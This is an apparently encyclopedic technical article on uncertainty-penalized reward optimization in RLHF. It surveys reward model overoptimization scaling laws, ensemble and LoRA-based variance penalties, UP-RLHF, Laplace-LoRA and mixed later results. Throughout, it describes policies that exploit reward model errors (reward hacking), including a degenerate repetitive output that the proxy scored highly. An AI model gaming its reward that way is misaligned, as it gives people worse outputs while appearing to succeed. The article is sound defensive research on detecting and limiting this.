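# Uncertainty-penalized reward optimization as a defense against reward model exploitation

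## Why subtract uncertainty from a learned reward

Uncertainty-penalized reward optimization is a family of methods for training language models and for choosing among their outputs. Developers often score a language model's responses with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. These scores contain errors. A language model trained long enough to raise its scores ends up producing responses that score well because of the errors, and people may like those responses less than the ones it produced earlier in training. Uncertainty-penalized methods subtract from each score an estimate of its uncertainty, so a response gets a lower score when the reward model's training data contains little that is relevant to it.

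The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the answer instead of a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality. Helpfulness, safety, tone and style still need a learned reward, which contains errors.

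### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

The raw material is a set of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point gives a response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Developers usually build the network by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with a small head that outputs a single number.

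The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding five points to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the absolute level of a reward carries no information. When several reward models score the same response, two of them can agree on every comparison yet differ by five points, and a measure of disagreement based on raw scores would count that difference as uncertainty. Shifting each model's scores to a common average removes the problem.

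There are two common ways to use the scores. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, which requires no further training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the language model, called the "policy" in this role. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely over many small updates.

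PPO runs usually include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximize becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. A response that is now ten times as likely as it was at the start costs about $2.3\beta$. Best-of-n sampling has no such term, but it moves the distribution of outputs too, by a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the usual formula, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The divergence therefore serves as a rough gauge of how hard either method has pushed.

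### What happens when the pushing goes on

Tracking the damage with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during optimization.

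The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell, a decline known as overoptimization. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed $d(a - c\,d)$ under best-of-n sampling and $d(a - c \log d)$ under PPO, where $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to optimize to the same degree, so KL divergence alone can't be used to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods.

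Larger proxies had a smaller $c$, so the gold reward fell more gently. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized by about as much as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't change the gold reward there, so it amounted to early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what annotators mark and what they want, because it defines the gold model's scores as the truth.

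Collecting more comparisons raises the reward a policy can reach, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward a policy could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed divergence. Taken at face value and ignoring constants, this means that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best reward by about 40%. For their smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits almost as well as its square root, so the exact exponent is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The practical advice is to let the divergence grow with $\log M$ and no faster.

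Their upper bound covers any policy whose only information about quality comes from the comparisons, including a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty computed from the same data. In this theory, no penalty can raise the bound; it can only help a policy get near the bound and stay there. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, which leaves out whatever a reward model carries over from pretraining, so the bound is a rough guide for real systems.

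### The argument for a penalty

The proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. One kind remains however much data is labelled. For example, annotators may split evenly on a pair of responses because the two are equally good or because tastes differ. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data, and more data could reduce it. A single reward model outputs one number, with no measure of its epistemic uncertainty.

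The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to have an ensemble of reward models score the same response. If the models were trained on the same comparisons but started from different random values, they should agree where the data determined the answer and disagree where it did not. Keeping five full copies of a large network takes a lot of memory, which low-rank adaptation can reduce. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this fine-tuning method, which freezes the pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 0.4% as many numbers to train. Ensemble members can then share one frozen network and differ only in their corrections.

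With these pieces in place, the case for the penalty comes down to four premises:

1. Optimizing a proxy reward selects for responses that the reward model overestimates.
2. Large overestimates cluster where the reward model's epistemic uncertainty is high.
3. Developers can measure that uncertainty while scoring a response.
4. Penalizing it gives up less in good responses than it saves in bad ones.

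Optimizing a learned reward selects for overestimates. The proxy reward equals true quality plus an error, so the response with the highest proxy reward will, on average, also have a high error. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, error accounts for half of any gain in proxy reward, on average. The gold reward still never falls in this case, but it rises more slowly than the proxy reward. An uncertainty penalty would not help here, because the uncertainty is the same for every response and subtracting a constant does not change their ranking.

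Both the penalty and the fall in the gold curve therefore depend on the reward model's errors being worse for some responses than for others. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mainly from responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy goes on to produce answers well past the length at which this stops being true. This explanation is an interpretation of their curves, and they did not measure it directly, but it makes an uncertainty penalty attractive because an ensemble ought to disagree on unfamiliar responses.

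Subtracting uncertainty relies on the assumption that the reward model is uncertain where its errors are large. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that a well-calibrated reward model should be very uncertain about responses far from its data. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a study of grid worlds and simulated robots, explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error stays below some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption allows high uncertainty where the error is small, which only sacrifices some reward, but it fails if uncertainty is low where the error is large, as can happen whenever all members of an ensemble make the same mistake.

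Zhai and colleagues also explain why the KL penalty is not enough on its own. It measures distance from the starting model, not from the reward model's data. The policy sometimes samples a poor response to which it now gives a lower probability than the starting model did. The logarithm in the KL term is then negative, so the "penalty" on that response becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates the response, both terms encourage the policy to produce it.

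A small ensemble of reward models gives only a crude estimate of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%. A single estimate can therefore be far off even when the members are independent draws, and models trained on the same data are not independent.

The premise about costs has the best theoretical support, which predates its application to language models. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies offline reinforcement learning, where a robot or simulated body must learn from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot experiment. The algorithm learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and trains a policy inside that model. The danger is that the policy drifts to situations where the model is wrong in the policy's favor. *MOPO*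 therefore replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error, and proves that the penalized return never exceeds the true one.

A one-step version for language models fits on a line. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r$ the true one, and suppose that they never differ by more than $u$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximizes the average of $\hat r - u$, then for any other policy $\pi$

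$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

In words, the penalized policy performs at least as well as any rival, minus twice the rival's average uncertainty. If some very good policy keeps to responses that the reward model can score reliably, the penalty reduces performance very little. If all the best responses are unusual ones that the model can't score reliably, the inequality guarantees almost nothing. The loss in performance therefore depends on the task and can't be determined from the inequality alone.

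The proof also assumes a true upper bound on the error, which nobody has for a neural network. Yu and colleagues instead used a heuristic, the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of their ensemble, and acknowledged that it came without guarantees. Even so, given only records of a simulated cheetah learning to run, their method taught it to jump with an average return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for a similar algorithm with no penalty and 1,809 for the best attempt in the records. In their problem, the uncertainty was about what would happen next. A language model's next state is known, because it is the text so far plus the new text, so the uncertainty is in the reward instead.

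### The formulas

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which cites *MOPO*, ran the first tests of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Suppose $k$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The paper compared three ways of turning these scores into one reward.

The ensemble mean averages the members' scores without a penalty, so one member with a wildly high score can still pull it up. Worst-case optimization takes the minimum score, which is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response, and has no setting to tune. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses $\lambda$. Zhai and colleagues instead penalize the standard deviation, measured against its running average over earlier samples. The choice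 between variance and standard deviation affects tuning because doubling all the rewards doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a $\lambda$ that suits one reward scale may be badly wrong on another.

A small example with five reward models and two responses shows how the rules differ. The models score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B at 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1. The population variance is 0.004 for A and 3.84 for B.

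| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −1 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.998 | −0.52 |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 0.968 | 0.42 |

Every rule except the mean ranks A above B. A small penalty on the variance is enough to reverse the mean's order, with any $\lambda$ above about 0.10. The table doesn't show that A is the better response. Three of the five models may have detected a real merit in B that the other two did not, and a penalty discards that possibility by design.

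For some years these rules were separate heuristics. In June 2026 Hahami and colleagues derived the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single expression. Treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$; for an ensemble, each member's score has probability $1/k$. Now imagine an adversary who may swap $p$ for any other distribution $Q$ in order to drag the expected reward down, but who pays $b$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$ for doing so. The lowest total that the adversary can reach is

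$$-b \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

and the distribution that reaches it weights each score in proportion to $e^{-r/b}$, so low scores count for more.

When $b$ is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is so high that the adversary leaves $p$ alone, and the expression becomes the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the expression becomes the minimum. In between, the expression expands into a series that begins with the mean minus variance$/(2b)$, followed by terms for skewness and other features of the distribution's shape. These later terms are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so uncertainty-weighted optimization is exact for Gaussian rewards, with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$.

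The standard-deviation rule is not on their list, but a closely related setup produces it. If the adversary has a fixed divergence limit $\rho$ instead of a penalty on divergence, the worst case for a Gaussian is the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations.

Response B's scores form two clumps, so they are far from Gaussian. At $b = 1$ the variance rule gives B −0.52 and the exact expression gives about −0.11, a minor disagreement. At $b = 0.25$ the variance rule gives −6.28, although no model scored B below −1. The exact expression gives about −0.77, because the adversary moves practically all the weight onto the two scores of −1, and the penalty for doing so, $0.25 \times \log(5/2)$ or about 0.23, raises the total from −1 to about −0.77. Both versions still rank A first. The difference would matter more in PPO, where the size of a reward affects the size of the update, and a score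 of −6.28 would cause a much larger update than the evidence warrants.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. (They divide by $k-1$ when computing the variance, where Coste and colleagues divide by $k$. With five members that makes the penalty 25% larger for the same $\lambda$.)

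Their derivation also covers the case without an adversary. Averaging over the uncertain reward, as in a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, flips the signs, and the effective reward becomes $b \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/b}]$, which is never below the mean. At $b = 1$, response B would then be worth about 2.5. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify a penalty. The only reason to prefer the pessimistic formula is the claim that optimization selects responses whose rewards are overestimated, and that it finds them where the reward model is unsure.

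The derivation also suggests a value for $\lambda$, but that value needs checking before use. Hahami and colleagues set $b$ equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$ for simplicity, which would fix $\lambda$ at $1/(2\beta)$ and leave nothing to tune. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal, since $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves and $b$ reflects distrust of the reward model. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in some of their PPO runs. Setting $b$ equal to $\beta$ would have made $\lambda$ 50, which gives response B a score of −190.6.

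## Penalizing disagreement among several reward models

Coste and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 with models that are tiny by current standards. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and scored the results. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings and differed only in random seed, which changed the starting values of the output head and the order of the training data. In one condition, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree at least about that often.

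Changing the seed was enough to give the five models different errors. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each 44-million-parameter model on its own, several led to overoptimization, but the one with the highest validation loss did not, so a developer could not have picked the safe model by its validation loss.

### How much the penalty adds to the ensemble

The best-of-n experiments went up to $n = 12{,}500$, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Replacing a single 44-million-parameter reward model with the ensemble raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. All three ways of combining the scores, including the plain mean, achieved roughly these gains, so most of the improvement came from having five models and not from penalizing their disagreement.

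With noisy labels, the gold reward peaked and then fell under the plain mean, but not under the minimum or the uncertainty penalty. The difference in final quality was still slight. Judged by the gold model, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single reward model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the uncertainty penalty and 58.3% for the minimum. These win rates are a safer guide than the percentage gains, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. With clean labels, the penalty had even less to correct, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to produce at the values of $n$ they could feasibly test.

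Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble and penalizing uncertainty each reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. The ensemble runs also stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

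The penalty also improved final quality more under PPO than under best-of-n sampling. With noisy labels, PPO's win rate against a single model rose from 50.8% for the plain mean to 59.0% with the penalty for the smallest reward models, and from 56.2% to 63.1% for the largest. Under best-of-n sampling, the gains were 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This is probably because best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the starting model already writes, while PPO can move the policy toward responses that the starting model would almost never produce.

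Measurements of the disagreement fit this account. When PPO optimized the plain mean under noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With an uncertainty penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, it grew by only about 20%. The penalized policy kept producing responses to which the reward models gave similar scores, and its gold reward was higher.

Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked about equally well. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may be compensating for a badly calibrated variance. If so, a value that suits one ensemble may not suit another. The number of ensemble members mattered more than $\lambda$. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. The variance estimate is already rough with five members, and by Hahami and colleagues' formula its relative error is 82% with four and 100% with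 three. This error can't fully explain why three members did worse than four, because the mean and the minimum, which don't use the variance, also improved with a fourth member.

In sample answers, the penalty reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The penalized policy's answer was shorter and more varied, but it put the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Reward models with 44 million parameters presumably contain little information about distances around Seattle, so that mistake would be unlikely to make their scores disagree.

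### UP-RLHF: from distance to disagreement

Zhai and colleagues call their method UP-RLHF, for uncertainty-penalized RLHF. Their starting point is a policy that should earn a high reward while staying close to $\pi_D$, the distribution of responses that produced the training data. This leads to the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_D(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Nobody can compute $\pi_D$, because the responses may come from people, the starting model and other language models. Researchers usually substitute the starting model, which gives the ordinary KL penalty. This fails for poor responses that the policy has made less likely but still samples occasionally, because the penalty on them becomes a bonus.

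UP-RLHF keeps the ordinary KL penalty and adds a second charge for the reward model's uncertainty $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} - \beta_2\, u(x,y)\right]$$

The argument is that a reward model should be most uncertain about responses that are rare under $\pi_D$, so $u$ can stand in for the distance that nobody can compute. This step is a heuristic. The original term grows as the policy makes a response more likely, while $u$ doesn't depend on the policy's probability for that response. The two quantities can also differ on long responses, since any particular long response has a tiny probability under $\pi_D$ but five reward models may agree about it perfectly. Penalizing disagreement may well be more useful, but experiments have to show that it is.

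#### Keeping the adapters different

To estimate $u$ with few added parameters, Zhai and colleagues trained five LoRA adapters on one frozen network. The adapters amounted to 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. But every adapter initially leaves the shared weights unchanged, because one of its two matrices starts at zero. Zhai and colleagues found that plain LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and they suspected that the members were too similar.

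Their remedy is an extra term in the reward models' training loss. Each adapter has a wide matrix $A_n$ with $r$ rows, and stacking the five gives a matrix $A$ with $5r$ rows. If the adapters are identical, the stack has no more independent rows than one adapter has. If they are all different, it can have five times as many. Maximizing the number of independent rows directly is computationally intractable, so the method maximizes a smooth substitute:

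$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the adapters can't raise the ratio just by growing larger. With five adapters of rank 8, for example, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{8}$ (about 2.8) if the adapters are identical and $\sqrt{40}$ (about 6.3) if they are fully independent.

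The ratio measures variety in the adapters' weights, which is not the same as variety in their mistakes. It also starts near its maximum, because each $A_n$ begins with random values and random rows with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to one another. The term can therefore do little except keep training from reducing this initial variety.

How the reward models are trained may matter as much. Coste and colleagues trained each one separately, but the UP-RLHF loss applies to the average of the five scores. One model's score can therefore rise while another's falls by the same amount without changing the loss, even on responses like those in the training data. Such disagreement would be unrelated to missing data.

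#### The penalized reward

With $u$ as the standard deviation of the five scores and $\bar u$ as its running average, the policy receives

$$\bar r(x,y) - \beta_2\,(u(x,y) - \bar u)$$

where $\bar r$ is the ensemble mean. A response of average uncertainty pays nothing, and one on which the members agree unusually well earns a small bonus. The subtraction keeps the rewards on a steady scale without changing which of two responses scores higher at a given moment.

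Zhai and colleagues also take the KL penalty out of the reward and optimize it separately, as the average of $-\beta_1 (\log \pi/\pi_{\text{start}})^2$. This term still pushes up the probability of poor, unlikely responses, even though a squared penalty can't become a bonus. When the policy gives a response less probability than the starting model did, raising that probability makes the square smaller. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the push equals that of an ordinary KL penalty with twice the coefficient. Any protection against those responses has to come from the uncertainty penalty.

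### What the UP-RLHF experiments found

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 350-million-parameter reward model, both from the OPT family. They relabelled the comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The second task used Anthropic Helpful, a dataset of conversations with an assistant in which people had chosen the better reply. For this task, they used versions of Llama2-7B as both the policy and the reward model, and kept the original human labels.

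They first checked the reward models by accuracy and by expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the rate at which it is right. The calculation sorts $N$ test comparisons into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by reward difference. For each bin it takes the gap between the average predicted probability, or confidence, and the share of comparisons that the model got right. It then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

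$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower values are better. Zhai and colleagues used 15 bins and rescaled each model's rewards so that the largest difference in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence.

| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Full fine-tuning | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
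| OPT | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 0.720 | 0.485 |

On Llama2-7B, the ensemble accounts for 2.5 points of the accuracy gain and the diversity term for one more. On OPT, the diversity term improved neither measure.

The calibration errors are strangely large. Under the usual definition, a model that is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20 if it predicts 50% for every comparison and 0.29 if it always predicts 99%. All six values in the table are far above both, so they are probably not on the usual scale, and their order is more informative than their size. The rescaling is also fragile, because one extreme comparison can change the confidence assigned to all the others.

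ECE is the wrong measure here because it checks the ensemble's average score on comparisons that resemble the training data, while the penalty needs members to disagree about the responses that a policy finds by exploiting errors. Zhai and colleagues tracked the ensemble's uncertainty as a policy moved away from its starting model. With the plain LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose sharply between a KL divergence of 0 and 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between roughly 50 and 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range, which is better evidence for the term than anything in the table.

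The most informative policy experiment compared training with and without the penalty on the summarization task, over four seeds. When the policy optimized only the mean of the diverse ensemble, it overoptimized significantly. With the penalty, uncertainty stayed within a narrow range and the overoptimization disappeared. The proxy reward ended up lower and the gold reward higher, as one would expect if the penalty kept the policy away from responses that the ensemble overrated. Zhai and colleagues note that it may also have kept the policy away from some good but unusual responses.

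UP-RLHF also achieved a higher gold reward than standard RLHF on both tasks, and on summarization it did so at a lower KL divergence. These gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because standard RLHF used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the two methods also differed in the number of reward models and how they were fine-tuned.

Both tasks used learned gold models instead of people to score responses. For summarization this is at least consistent, because the gold model also produced the labels, so its scores define what the reward model was supposed to learn. In the Anthropic Helpful test, the labels came from people and the judge was a separate model with 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of the reward model under test. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it had been trained on more data. It is still imperfect, so a policy could score higher by moving toward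 responses that the judge overrates.

### Later tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy, and asked whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results.

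Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds, so the members differed in their data as well as their seeds. Averaging the scores brought no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone. Training one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Its advantage was less clear with larger reward models. With 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the ensemble mean and minimum improved more than the other methods, and by the fourth round they came close to the pooled-data result. Wolf and colleagues did not test a variance penalty.

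In April 2026, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues reported a less favorable result for the penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used an ensemble penalty as a baseline for their own method, which needs only one reward model. They trained policies with Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that draws several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A constant added to every reward cancels out in this algorithm, so the running mean in UP-RLHF would have no effect. The table shows the percentage of each policy's outputs that beat a reference response, according to the gold model.

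| Task and policy | Starting model | Trained, no penalty | Trained, ensemble penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The penalty helped again on AlpacaFarm, the collection of instructions that Coste and colleagues used. Training without the penalty left both policies worse than they started, while training with it left them at about the level of the starting model. On TL;DR, where training without a penalty was already working, the penalty made all four policies worse.

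Some of this may be because Ono and colleagues tested a weak version of the baseline. They had a reason to favor their own method, and they used three reward models, the ensemble size that did worst for Coste and colleagues. Those three were also smaller than the single reward model in the comparison. Reward model size doesn't seem to be the explanation, though. With three full-sized reward models, the smallest policy's win rate on TL;DR was 5.9%, no better than before. With a different judge, Gemma-3-27B, the penalized version of that policy also scored below the unpenalized one, at 3.5% against 13.3%. Several of the other penalized results come from a single seed, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

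The 6.1% is the most troubling number in the table because it is well below the starting model's 15.7%. If the penalty were merely too cautious, the policy should have stayed close to where it began. The penalty may have steered the policy toward poor summaries simply because the reward models agreed about them. Or the three models may all have overrated the same poor summaries. No penalty on disagreement could have helped then, because an error that all the models share leaves their disagreement unchanged, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves.

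## Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model

Developers can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble by calculating how far one reward model's weights could change before the training comparisons became much less probable. If changes within that range greatly alter a response's score, the comparisons did not determine that score precisely. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) applied this idea to best-of-n sampling.

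### From trained weights to a variance

Their method, Laplace-LoRA, adds a calculation after ordinary training. A prior distribution over the LoRA weights, here a Gaussian centered on zero, combines with the data to give a posterior distribution, which favors weights that explain the comparisons well. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network, so the method approximates it. The procedure has four steps:

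1. Train the reward model with LoRA in the usual way, which gives weights $\hat\theta$ and scores $\hat r(x,y)$.
2. Approximate the logarithm of the posterior near $\hat\theta$ by a quadratic function. This is the Laplace approximation, and it makes the posterior a Gaussian centered on $\hat\theta$. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the curvature, so a weight has a small variance if changing it slightly would make the data much less probable.
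3. Treat the score as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\theta$. If $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights, the score then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat r(x,y)$ and variance $\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g$.
4. Subtract either $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $k\Lambda$ from the score, where the developer chooses $k$.

LoRA keeps the calculation manageable, because the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every trained weight.

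The form of the curvature explains why the variance can grow away from the training data. For Bradley–Terry comparisons and a linearized model, it is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the gradients of the two responses in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability of the annotator's choice, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance). The covariance $\Sigma$ is $H^{-1}$. Each comparison adds curvature only in the direction in which its two responses differ.

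Suppose the gradient has two entries, $\lambda = 1$, and 100 training comparisons each involve responses that differ only in the first entry, by one unit. If the model gives each choice a probability of 73%, the curvature is about 20.7 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A response with gradient (1, 0) then has a variance of about 0.05, while one with gradient (0, 1) has a variance of 1. Variance grows with the square of the gradient's length, so a response with gradient (3, 0) has a variance of about 0.43. The reward can therefore also be uncertain when a familiar feature takes an extreme value.

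The formula measures distance from the data in the model's own gradient features. Two responses that look quite different to a reader are therefore close together if their gradients are similar, and a bizarre response can have a low variance if its gradient lies along directions that the comparisons cover well. In a direction that no comparison covers, the variance comes entirely from the prior, so changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 in the example would raise the variance of the (0, 1) response from 1 to 10.

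### The penalty in best-of-n sampling

Yang and colleagues used the same setup as Coste and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They built the proxy reward model by adding rank-8 LoRA corrections to a 70-million-parameter network. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ranked them by proxy reward. They then used the ranking to calculate the expected result of best-of-$n$ sampling for every smaller $n$ without drawing new responses.

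Selecting responses with the ordinary reward model led to overoptimization when $n$ was very large. Both forms of the penalty reduced the problem, and the penalty grew with $n$, as expected if larger samples contain more responses unlike the training data. Laplace-LoRA leaves the mean score unchanged, so any improvement over the ordinary reward model must come from subtracting the uncertainty. In that respect, this is a cleaner test of the penalty than the ensemble experiments, where most of the gain came from averaging several models.

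The variance penalty did slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty, mainly at small $n$, and it held up better when Yang and colleagues raised $k$ as high as 30. This is probably because squaring shrinks small uncertainties. If two responses have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, then at $k = 10$ their standard-deviation penalties differ by 1 and their variance penalties by only 0.3. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the differences are 10 and 30. When most responses have small standard deviations, a large $k$ on the variance mostly affects the few that are very uncertain.

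Combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble improved the results further. This suggests the two estimates pick up partly different errors, but the experiments cover only one small proxy.

The reported results for the method all come from best-of-n sampling, not reinforcement learning. The workshop version's conclusion mentions a gain in RLHF, with the highest gold reward and no KL penalty, but the paper reports no results to support this. The first version doesn't make the claim and also tests only best-of-n sampling. The workshop version does include an RLHF run with the unpenalized proxy to demonstrate overoptimization. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, an overoptimized policy never named one. It wrote that companies should "ensure transparency and ensure integrity", then kept repeating "ensure", "integrity", "compliance" and "quality" until the text broke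 off. The proxy scored this response at 7.1 and the gold model scored it at −0.9. Yang and colleagues don't give its Laplace variance, so the example doesn't show whether an uncertainty penalty would have helped.

### AdvPO: one worst case for the whole policy

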